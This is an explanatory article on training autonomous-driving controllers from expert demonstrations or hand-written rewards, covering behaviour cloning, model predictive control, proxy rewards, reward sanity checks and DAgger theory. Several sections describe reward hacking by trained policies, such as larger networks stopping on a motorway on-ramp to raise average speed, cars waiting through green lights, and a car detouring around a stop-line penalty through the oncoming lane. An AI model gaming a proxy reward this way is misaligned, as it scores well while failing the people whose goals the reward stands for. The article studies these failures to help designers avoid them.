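# Demonstrations versus hand-written rewards in autonomous control

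## Demonstrations, rewards and planning: the basic ideas

Autonomous control is the branch of robotics and machine learning that deals with machines that choose their own movements, such as a car that steers itself or an arm that picks parts out of a bin. Engineers have two main ways of telling such a machine what they want. They can record an expert doing the task and train the machine to copy the recordings, or they can write a formula that scores behaviour and have the machine look for behaviour with a high score. Copied behaviour is hard to redirect towards a goal the expert was not pursuing, and a written formula often gives its highest score to behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) proposed a combined method that learns from recordings how probable each course of movement is for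 an expert, then searches for the most expert-like course that reaches a chosen goal.

Driving is a common test case, partly because recordings of human drivers are easy to collect in bulk (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017, *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*).

### States, actions and returns

A car is approaching a junction in a country where traffic keeps to the right, and its passenger wants to go left. The navigation system's route planner, which picks the roads, has supplied a few waypoints, or map positions the car should reach. The last waypoint is some way down the road on the left. A painted line separates the car's lane from the oncoming lane, where another car is coming towards it.

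The state is the situation at one moment, including the position and speed of both cars. The sensors show only part of the state, called the observation. An action is what the car does in one time step, typically a steering angle and an acceleration, with braking as negative acceleration. A trajectory is a sequence of states, such as the car's positions over the next four seconds. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation.

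A reward function gives each step of behaviour a number. For Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, that number depends on the state s, the action a and the state that follows. The return G of a trajectory τ with n states is the sum of those numbers:

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a metre gained now counts for more than a metre gained a minute from now, but the plain sum of rewards is easier to reason about.

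One policy can produce many trajectories, because the other driver may or may not slow down. Engineers therefore judge a policy by its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it might produce. People who work on motion planning or control theory usually minimise a cost, which is the reward with its sign flipped, and this is equivalent to maximising the reward. Knox and colleagues observe that even a perfect optimiser can be no better than the measure it optimises.

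### Copying the expert

A demonstration is a recording of an expert's behaviour, paired with what the expert could observe. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's next action from the observation. Codevilla and colleagues built their driving system on this idea. Their network took as input a camera image and, where a reliable reading existed, the car's speed, and it output a steering angle and an acceleration. Training reduced the squared difference between these outputs and the human driver's choices.

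Learning from demonstrations lets a designer train a driving system without defining good driving. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, names car driving and conversational systems as tasks where experts can supply demonstrations but a good reward function is hard to design. At a junction, human drivers mostly stay on their own side of the line and give way to oncoming traffic, so a network that predicts their actions well will mostly do the same. However, small errors can carry it into situations that no expert recorded, where it makes larger ones.

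Behaviour cloning assumes that the observation determines the expert's action, but this is not true at a junction. Two drivers with the same view may turn opposite ways because they are going to different places, and the image does not show their destinations. If half the recorded drivers steered 30 degrees left and half steered 30 degrees right, the single prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, zero degrees, which is straight ahead and matches none of the drivers. Pomerleau, an early builder of neural-network drivers, reported a related failure in which the network produced two very different directions at a fork and the steering often oscillated between them.

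A model that predicts a probability for each option avoids the averaging, but it still has no basis for choosing the passenger's road. Codevilla and colleagues write that a car driven this way would "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections." The navigation system has the waypoints, but the network has no input for them.

Their remedy was to give the network a command during training that matched the driver's intention, such as "turn right at the next intersection". After training, a passenger or route planner could direct the car with the same fixed set of commands. Rhinehart and colleagues object that such goals are simple, that engineers must choose them before training, and that the recordings need explicit labels. They wanted to reach goals for which no demonstration exists.

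### Maximising a score

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high expected return, usually by trial and error. It needs no expert, but it can need a very large number of trials. Murphy notes that leading methods based on plain trial and error use millions of frames to learn Atari video games, and that OpenAI's controller for a robot hand needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Changing the reward generally requires more training.

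Planning with a dynamics model is the more flexible alternative. A dynamics model predicts what happens after an action, whether or not an expert would take it. For example, given a car's position and speed, it can predict where the car will be a tenth of a second after the wheel is turned hard left. Engineers can write such a model from physics or fit it to recorded motion. The recordings don't need to contain rewards, so, as Murphy explains, one model can work with any reward function supplied later. A new destination changes the waypoints and therefore the reward, but doesn't require a new model.

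The software plans in short rounds. In each round, it generates many sequences of actions for the next few seconds, runs each through the dynamics model to get a trajectory, and adds up the rewards along it. It carries out the first part of the sequence with the highest return, observes where the car is, and plans again from there. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. They usually call it model predictive control when the software fixes the whole sequence in advance in each round, without allowing for new observations along the way.

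The software can propose sequences in different ways. The simplest, random shooting, draws them at random and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method draws them from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best few, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats until the scores are good enough.

Rhinehart and colleagues built a driving system in which each plan consisted of 40 positions, spaced a tenth of a second apart to cover four seconds of travel. The system had three layers, a common arrangement in autonomous vehicles. A route planner supplied waypoints that were roughly in the right lanes but took no account of other traffic. A path planner computed a trajectory towards those waypoints, and a simple feedback controller converted it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The system made a new plan after a set number of control steps.

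Replanning reduces the effect of errors in the dynamics model. If the model overestimates how sharply the car can turn, the next round of planning starts from the car's real position, so the error does not accumulate. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives this as the reason model predictive control often succeeds even with inaccurate models.

Fixing the actions in advance can lead to the wrong choice, as a small example from Murphy shows. An agent makes two moves, each either up or down. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, one second move is worth 30 and the other is worth nothing, but the better move depends on the state. Going down first is worth 20 whatever the second move. A planner that must choose both moves at the start values going up at 15 and so goes down, while one that accounts for observing the state before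 the second move values going up at 30. A car at a junction faces much the same choice whenever creeping forward would reveal what the oncoming driver is about to do.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

All of this assumes a reward function worth maximising. According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a self-driving car's reward function would have to account for arrival time, passenger comfort, compliance with traffic law and various other things, many of them hard to measure, and weigh them against each other. Knox and colleagues add fuel, wear on the vehicle, pollution and the effects on cyclists and pedestrians.

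The true reward is the score that would capture everything the designers and other stakeholders care about. Usually nobody writes it down. The machine instead maximises a proxy reward, which may be a formula somebody wrote or a score that another program learned from data. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. It also gives a simpler example, in which a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner values each at 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the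 first at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy can therefore leave something out and still be safe to maximise. It becomes dangerous when it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order to the owner, and such pairs are hard to rule out by inspection when there are more than a handful of possible behaviours.

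Proxy rewards tend to look sensible when designers choose them. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. A designer might pick speed because, in ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a strong optimiser will also find other ways of driving, and in those a higher average speed may not mean a shorter commute. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

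### Possible behaviour and desirable behaviour

The junction example shows how this affects planning. Suppose the proxy reward gives one point for each metre of progress towards the waypoint in the next four seconds. One plan waits for the oncoming car and gains 5 metres. Another cuts the corner, spends two seconds on the wrong side of the lane line, pulls in front of the oncoming car and gains 20 metres. The planner picks the second plan because it scores higher.

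A designer who sees this might subtract 100 points for a collision. Cutting the corner still scores higher than waiting, 20 to 5, as long as the dynamics model predicts a miss, and a miss by a few centimetres scores the same as a miss by ten metres. Subtracting 2 points for each second over the line lowers the score for cutting the corner to 16, which is still more than 5. At 10 points a second, it scores zero and the car waits, as it should. But if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane on an empty road, and the car could gain 25 metres by spending three seconds over the line, that plan scores minus 5. Standing still scores zero, so the car stays behind the lorry.

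The numbers are made up, but the problem is general. A planner picks the highest-scoring trajectory its dynamics model can represent, so it will choose a bad trajectory if even one outscores all the acceptable ones. With only three steering positions and three pedal positions to choose from every tenth of a second, four seconds of driving allow more than 10³⁸ sequences of actions, most of which no reasonable driver would consider. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that the model learns the dynamics of possible behaviour rather than desirable behaviour. The planner therefore relies entirely on the reward to distinguish the two.

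Model predictive control accepts hard constraints easily, and a rule against crossing the line would stop the car from cutting the corner without any weighing of points. But the same rule would also keep the car stuck behind the lorry. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights, which seems right. The search can also go wrong with a well-chosen score, because it may settle on a trajectory unlike anything in the data used to build the dynamics model. The model's predictions are unreliable there, so the car may not achieve the high return predicted.

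A policy that copies experts has the opposite weakness. It seldom cuts corners because the drivers in its recordings seldom did, so nobody had to specify a penalty for cutting them. It can also pass a broken-down lorry if enough of those drivers passed one. But it doesn't respond to a new waypoint down the left-hand road, because it was trained to reproduce what drivers tend to do at similar junctions, regardless of where each driver was going.

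## How hand-written driving rewards go wrong

The reward in the junction example had only three terms, and one setting of them left the car stuck behind a broken-down lorry. Everyday driving needs many more terms. Knox and colleagues explain why such rewards are hard to write. They also checked published rewards and found that most had faults that a few lines of arithmetic can expose.

### Why driving is hard to score

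A driving reward has to put very different things on one scale. Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. Even progress, which looks easy to measure, is hard to reward correctly. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that drops every passenger halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although most people would prefer the second service.

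The scale also has to suit passengers, pedestrians, residents, manufacturers and regulators, who all have a stake in how a car drives. The weight each group should get may differ between regions, or even for the same car in different circumstances.

Much of the value of a drive comes at the end, when the car either arrives or doesn't. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute drive contains 6,000 decisions, and a reward based only on the final result gives a learning algorithm little information about which of them mattered. Designers are therefore tempted to add rewards during the drive.

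Finally, there is no accepted test for reward functions. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of the people affected. In practice, designers train a policy, watch it drive, and guess which reward term caused any behavior they dislike.

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks as a partial remedy. They applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so they usually had to write to the researchers. An incomplete description is one of the warning signs they check for.

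### Points for method instead of results

The first check is for reward shaping, which means giving points for behaviour that should lead to good results, in addition to points for the results themselves. Shaping can speed up learning a great deal. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly used it and another two arguably did. Their reward functions gave cars points for staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight, and deducted points for changing lanes or overlapping the oncoming lane.

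Each of these is reasonable advice to a learner driver but wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In one racing game, the car missed the best trajectories partly because it was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track.

Legitimate reward terms can also discourage safe driving. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. But saving fuel has some value of its own, and with the right weights, the reward favours using fuel to avoid a crash. Being in the centre of the lane is valuable only for the safety it usually brings, so a car that gives up safety to stay centred gets nothing worthwhile in return, even though its reward increases.

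Potential-based shaping is one safe way to shape a reward. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, such as minus the remaining distance to the goal, and adds the change in potential to the reward at each step. The car gains points when it approaches the goal and loses just as many when it moves back, so driving in circles gains nothing. If discounting and the final state are handled correctly, the extra points don't change which policies are best. Eight of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, but none of the eight papers separated the shaping terms from the true goals or offered a guarantee of this kind.

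### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares the returns of two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, because people find it easier to say which of two drives is better than to give one a number. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. Six of the seven were for driving on roads, and the other came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

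The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, barely penalised collision damage. It gave one point for each metre of progress and subtracted collision damage, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.00002. The worst possible crash therefore cancelled out only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Driving half of a one-kilometre trip earned about 500 points even if it ended in a crash, compared with none for staying parked.

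Ranking the two drives correctly is not enough, because the crash penalty may still be far too small. The third check therefore asks how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose that a successful 1 km trip earns 100 points, half a trip earns 50, and a crash costs 100. A drive that crashes halfway then scores −50, and staying parked scores zero, so this reward passes the second check. Let p be the chance that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

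0 = 100p − 50(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3. At that point, two trips in three end in a crash. Three typical trips cover 1 km plus two halves, or 2 km in all, with two crashes. The reward therefore breaks even at one crash per kilometre, and any driver slightly better than that scores more by driving than by staying at home.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. At the break-even point, the points earned by covering distance equal the points lost in crashes. If r is the reward per kilometre, C is the crash penalty and K is the average number of kilometres between crashes, then

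C = r × K

The penalty a designer needs does not depend on the length of the trip. It equals the reward per kilometre multiplied by the number of kilometres per crash that people will tolerate. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) quotes an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. At 100 points per kilometre, ruling out a higher crash rate than that would require a penalty of 82.9 million points, compared with the 100 points used in the example.

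Published rewards were not much closer. One of the two that passed the second check was for crossing junctions. It gave 1 point for reaching the far side and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each fifth of a second. At junctions with a clear view, the time limit was 20 seconds, so a car that never moved lost 1 point. If we ignore the small time penalty while driving, trying to cross has the same average score as never moving when −1 = p − 10(1 − p), where p is the chance of crossing safely. This gives p = 9/11, or two crashes in every eleven attempts. The time penalty makes this worse by lowering the score for staying still.

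Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with a rough estimate of how often legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

The usual argument for small crash penalties is that a policy crashes constantly when it starts training, and too large a penalty would teach it to stand still, so it would never get any practice. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they would start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Either way, the final reward reflects the level of risk people want.

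They also suggest pricing everything in money, so that no one has to invent weights. Some prices already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million.

### Loopholes and trial and error

The fourth check is for loopholes, which are bad behaviours that a trained policy has learned because they increase its reward. Besides incomplete descriptions, the warning signs include missing attributes, redundant attributes and trial-and-error design. If a reward for progress leaves out passenger comfort, the policy isn't penalised for braking violently. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repairs, the reward counts damage to the car twice.

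Trial-and-error design means training a policy, watching it, and changing the reward until the policy behaves as intended. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. This method probably explains why the review found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would have noticed a car driving in circles and changed the weights. But it tunes the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Designers often train for longer once they have settled on the reward, without having checked what a stronger optimiser will do with it.

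### More capable agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy, then scored the policies with a true reward they had also defined.

They sort the mistakes in their proxies into three kinds. A proxy with the wrong weights measures the right things but gives one of them too much or too little importance, for example by penalizing acceleration too little when acceleration causes carbon emissions. A proxy with the wrong concept measures something related to what people care about, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its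 motorways may push congestion onto side streets.

The best-known case is a motorway on-ramp, where the reward again used average speed as a proxy for short commutes. In the simulation, a model of human driving controlled the cars already on the motorway, and the trained policy controlled autonomous cars, including those that needed to merge. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

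An invented example shows why stopping produced a higher reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway at 30 metres per second and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stops, the other 19 continue at 30 and the average is 28.5. The proxy, average speed, is higher when the car stops, even though the people in it never reach their destination.

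Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply as the networks grew, because the policy had switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer who tested only small networks on the ramp would have seen cars merging properly and had little warning that a larger network would behave differently.

This kind of harm was caused by one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with the wrong scope. Most trial-and-error design consists of adjusting weights, and these cases suggest that this may miss the more dangerous mistakes, though nine cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

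Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward is not a reliable safeguard either. The two had a strong positive correlation in most cases, including some where the policy hacked the reward, but the on-ramp proxy had a negative correlation.

Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same traffic task to test a training method that keeps a policy close to a trusted one from the start.

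### Simple rewards and very large simulations

All this suggests that stronger optimisation makes a flawed reward more dangerous. But two projects from 2025 produced good simulated drivers with fairly simple rewards and far more training.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) started from problems with a popular shaped reward that came with Roach, an earlier driving system. That reward scores a car on how well it matches a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute. At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green for a short one, and some policies learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red.

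Their replacement is mainly a payment for progress along the route. The reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step. Each factor p is 1 if the car keeps a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it breaks it. A car that covers 0.2% of the route while breaking a rule with a factor of 0.5 therefore earns 0.1 points. A serious violation, such as a collision, ends the drive, and T takes away one more point for a collision or a red-light violation. A whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't earn more by waiting or circling.

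The simple reward gave the learner fewer hints, and with 256 samples in each training batch it led to a driving score of 21 out of 100, against 34 for the Roach reward. With 1,024 samples per batch, the simple reward reached 38, while the Roach reward fell to 2 because its policies settled into not driving on many routes. Large batches let many computers collect experience in parallel, so Jaeger and colleagues could then train with 300 million samples, which raised the simple reward's score to 64. A planner trained by imitation scored 62, and a hand-written program with advance knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded real traffic, their policy scored 90.6 when the other vehicles reacted to it, compared with 82.7 for the best planner trained purely by imitation and 92.1 for a rule-based planner.

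This reward fails the second sanity check, because a car that crashes halfway keeps 49 points while a parked car has none. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty small so that a car early in training would not learn to stand still. The loss of the remaining 50 points is mostly what discourages crashing, and that works well if the car can complete the route safely. But it gives the car no reason to refuse a trip in thick fog, when a crash is likely.

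Researchers still use shaped rewards. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a new driving system with separate reward terms for speed, lane position, heading, steering and the end of the drive. They took the rules for the desired speed from Roach.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked at a much larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, trains by self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and its training used no recordings of human drivers.

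The reward, though described as minimalistic, has nine parts. It rewards reaching goals and moving forward, penalises collisions, leaving the road, discomfort, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light, and includes terms for staying centred in the lane and parallel to it. Most of the weights varied at random from one simulated driver to the next, and each driver could see only its own. The traffic therefore included cautious drivers, reckless ones and a few who were willing to go the wrong way, and the network had to handle all of them. After training, engineers could choose a driving style by setting the weights.

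The resulting policy beat the previous best results on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on recorded driving from any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan. In a long simulation among copies of itself, with reward weights that favoured safety, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

The indifference calculation would not have predicted this. In the long test, the policy lost 4 points for a collision at 10 metres per second and gained 1 for each goal. If goals are 200 metres apart, the widest normal spacing between successive waypoints, the reward breaks even at one crash every 800 metres. The policy crashed millions of times less often than that because a trip with a crash always scored less than the same trip without one, and after enough practice the policy could nearly always avoid crashing. The calculation shows how much risk a reward makes worthwhile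 when the only choice is between a risky trip and no trip, so it doesn't predict how often a skilled policy will crash. A weak penalty matters most when safety and progress conflict, and simulated traffic may contain few such cases.

Gigaflow also needed careful design outside its reward. Its discount factor was 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so waiting ten seconds at a red light reduced the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and waiting a minute reduced it by about 18%. Running a long red light and taking the penalty could therefore score more than waiting. To prevent this, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds during training, and the policy still stopped at longer ones in the benchmarks.

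A recent attempt to reproduce Gigaflow suggests that the details of a reward matter. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller networks by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30, against 93 for Gigaflow. They attributed about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to a difference between their rule and CARLA's for cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed. The other 16% were reward hacking. The penalty applied to a stop line that covered only the car's own lane, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane.

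Sisask and colleagues' reward had no term for stop signs, because their map did not distinguish them from give-way signs. The policy generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. Most of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched were harmless, but 14% created a dangerous situation. They were puzzled that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, since as far as they could tell it used almost the same penalty. Evidently, not every policy trained on a reward with a loophole will exploit it.

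Strong simulation results also do not show how well such policies would drive on real roads. Gigaflow's policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, but a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to camera-like images. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise a reward can drift away from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds that self-play often fits a policy to the habits of its own copies, though it credits Gigaflow's varied weights with reducing the problem. For this reason, some newer systems, such as the one in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), add a little recorded human driving.

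### What the reward teaches a network to look at

Driving agents trained with different rewards can be equally successful but learn to use different information. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) compared three agents that had the same network design and training data but different rewards. The basic reward consisted only of penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal reward added points for progress and a penalty for leaving the route. The complete reward added terms for speed and comfort, and a penalty that grew as the predicted time to a collision fell below 1.5 seconds. All three agents succeeded in about 97% of test scenarios.

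The agents' networks use attention, which gives each part of the input a share of the total weight. The basic agent gave 7.1% of its attention to the planned route, the minimal agent 33.5% and the complete agent 16.4%. The complete agent gave 5.6% of its attention to other vehicles, compared with the minimal agent's 4.2%. In 16 of the 26 scenarios suitable for the comparison, the complete agent gave vehicles more attention than the minimal agent did even when no collision threatened, by an average of 151%.

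A designer could use such measurements to look for faults that a success rate doesn't show, such as an agent that gives little attention to other traffic until it is nearly too late. But they should be interpreted cautiously, because the figure for the basic agent comes from only three scenarios and researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a network's decisions at all.

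## Copying an expert: drift, copied faults and the problem of new goals

Behaviour cloning needs no reward function, so its designer can't get the weights of one wrong. The network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the expert. If the demonstrations contain N pairs of an observation o and the action a that the expert took, the usual loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) × [log π_θ(a₁ | o₁) + … + log π_θ(a_N | o_N)]

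Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π_θ(a | o) is the probability it gives to action a after observation o. The loss for a pair is about 0.1 if the network gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. If the network predicts one steering angle with a fixed spread around it, reducing this loss is equivalent to reducing the squared error that Codevilla and colleagues used.

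Every observation in the formula comes from a drive the expert controlled. After training, the network has control, and its actions affect its next observations. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the network encounters in use. A network can therefore have a very low loss and still drive badly.

### How small errors grow

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a network trained to copy an expert's driving in a video game. A small steering error takes the car slightly off centre. The screen now looks unlike most of the training pictures, so the network is more likely to make another error, which takes the car towards the edge of the road, where the expert hardly ever went. Often the car then drives off the road. The network predicted the expert's steering almost as well on unseen frames as on its training frames,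 so it had not simply memorised its data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on how much worse a policy can do than the expert it copies. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. The policy's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

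For a four-second drive with ten decisions a second, T is 40. If ε is 0.01, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most 40 × 0.01, or 0.4. Until the first disagreement, the policy receives the same inputs the expert would have received. After that, nothing is guaranteed, and all 40 decisions could each incur the maximum loss of 1. Multiplying 0.4 by 40 gives a bound of 16, which is T²ε, so doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

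Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning and then lets the trained policy drive. The expert doesn't take over, but labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. If the policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the next policy learns how the expert would steer back.

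The guarantee depends on how easily the expert could recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations it meets when it drives has an extra cost of at most uTε. With u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.4 instead of 16. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn could make every later step as bad as possible, u could be 40, which would bring the bound back to 16. The same ε may also be harder to achieve, because the network has to learn the right action in many more kinds of situation.

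Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so a large enough error sends the kart over the edge. The policy was a simple linear formula that turned a 25 × 19 pixel image into a steering angle. With ordinary cloning, more laps of expert driving did not improve the policy, because the laps were much alike and none included a recovery. Bagnell reports that the cloned driver failed three to four times a lap. DAgger added one lap of labels per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so no recording showed what to do when standing next to one.

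### What later theory changed

DAgger needs an expert on call, which can be expensive or impossible, so it matters whether recordings alone could do as well. The bound of 16 assumes that mistakes are spread out, so that up to 40% of drives contain one. But an error rate of 0.01 could also come from a policy that is wrong throughout 1% of drives and perfect in the rest. Its extra cost would be at most 0.01 × 40, or 0.4, the same as DAgger's. The limit on extra cost therefore depends on the share of drives that contain any disagreement with the expert.

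Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss above controls this share directly. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses among M possible policies, one of which is the expert's. With n demonstrations, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × log(2M/δ) / n

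where R is the most reward a drive can earn and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall to 1% of R, whether a drive has 40 decisions or 40,000. If every decision can earn up to 1 point, R grows with the length of the drive and so does the bound, but it grows in proportion to T instead of T². Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this in general, even with an expert on call.

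Their result requires the same network to make the decision at every step, which is usual in practice. The network must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, an assumption Bagnell calls "generally far too strict". If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as human drivers do, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

The analysis by Foster and colleagues treats any difference from the expert as a disagreement. That suits a game with a few buttons but not steering, because a network that predicts an angle will almost never match the driver's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied this case in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* and found a much worse bound. For some systems, the error while driving exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially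 with the length of the drive. An error that grows by 10% a step, for instance, is about 45 times as large after 40 steps and about 2,000 times as large after 80.

This can happen even in a stable system, one that damps out disturbances if left alone. The proof uses two such systems, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which one it is controlling. Each system has its own expert, whose way of correcting errors works there but amplifies errors in the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the expert. In a simulation of a similar system, random or zero commands led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than the cloned policies.

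The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with no randomness or with random noise that is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the system is unstable without the expert's corrections, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can be guaranteed to avoid exponential growth in error. Both are worst-case results. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk.

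Two common robotics techniques help prevent errors from growing exponentially. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that one of them, action chunking, prevents this growth in stable systems. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out without observing the state again. Reacting less often reduces errors because it gives the system time to damp out a disturbance before the network can make it worse.

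One recommendation for systems that need active correction is to add random noise to the expert's actions while recording. The noise pushes the vehicle slightly off course, so the recordings show the expert steering back. This provides much of the benefit of DAgger without requiring an expert to label a policy's mistakes. On a simulated humanoid, adding simple noise was more reliable than DAgger.

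A car keeps drifting if someone holds the wheel a degree off centre. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a low-level controller can make a robot behave like a stable system if the policy outputs target positions and the controller steers towards them. Rhinehart and colleagues' driving system has this structure.

### Copying the wrong cause

A network can reach a low loss without learning why the expert acts as they do. Suppose its input includes the car's own speed, and the driver has stopped at a red light. In recordings with ten frames a second, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary in the next frame, so the rule "if stationary, stay stationary" predicts the driver's use of the pedals very well. But the driver braked because of the red light, and the zero speed was only a result of the braking. A car that follows the rule therefore never sets off when the light turns green.

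Causal confusion, the subject of a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, occurs when the learner copies a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, explain the underlying difference as one between seeing and doing. An onlooker who infers the state of a traffic light from a stationary car is answering a question about seeing. Cloning learns from answers to questions of this kind, but a driver has to answer questions about doing, such as whether braking hard will prevent an accident.

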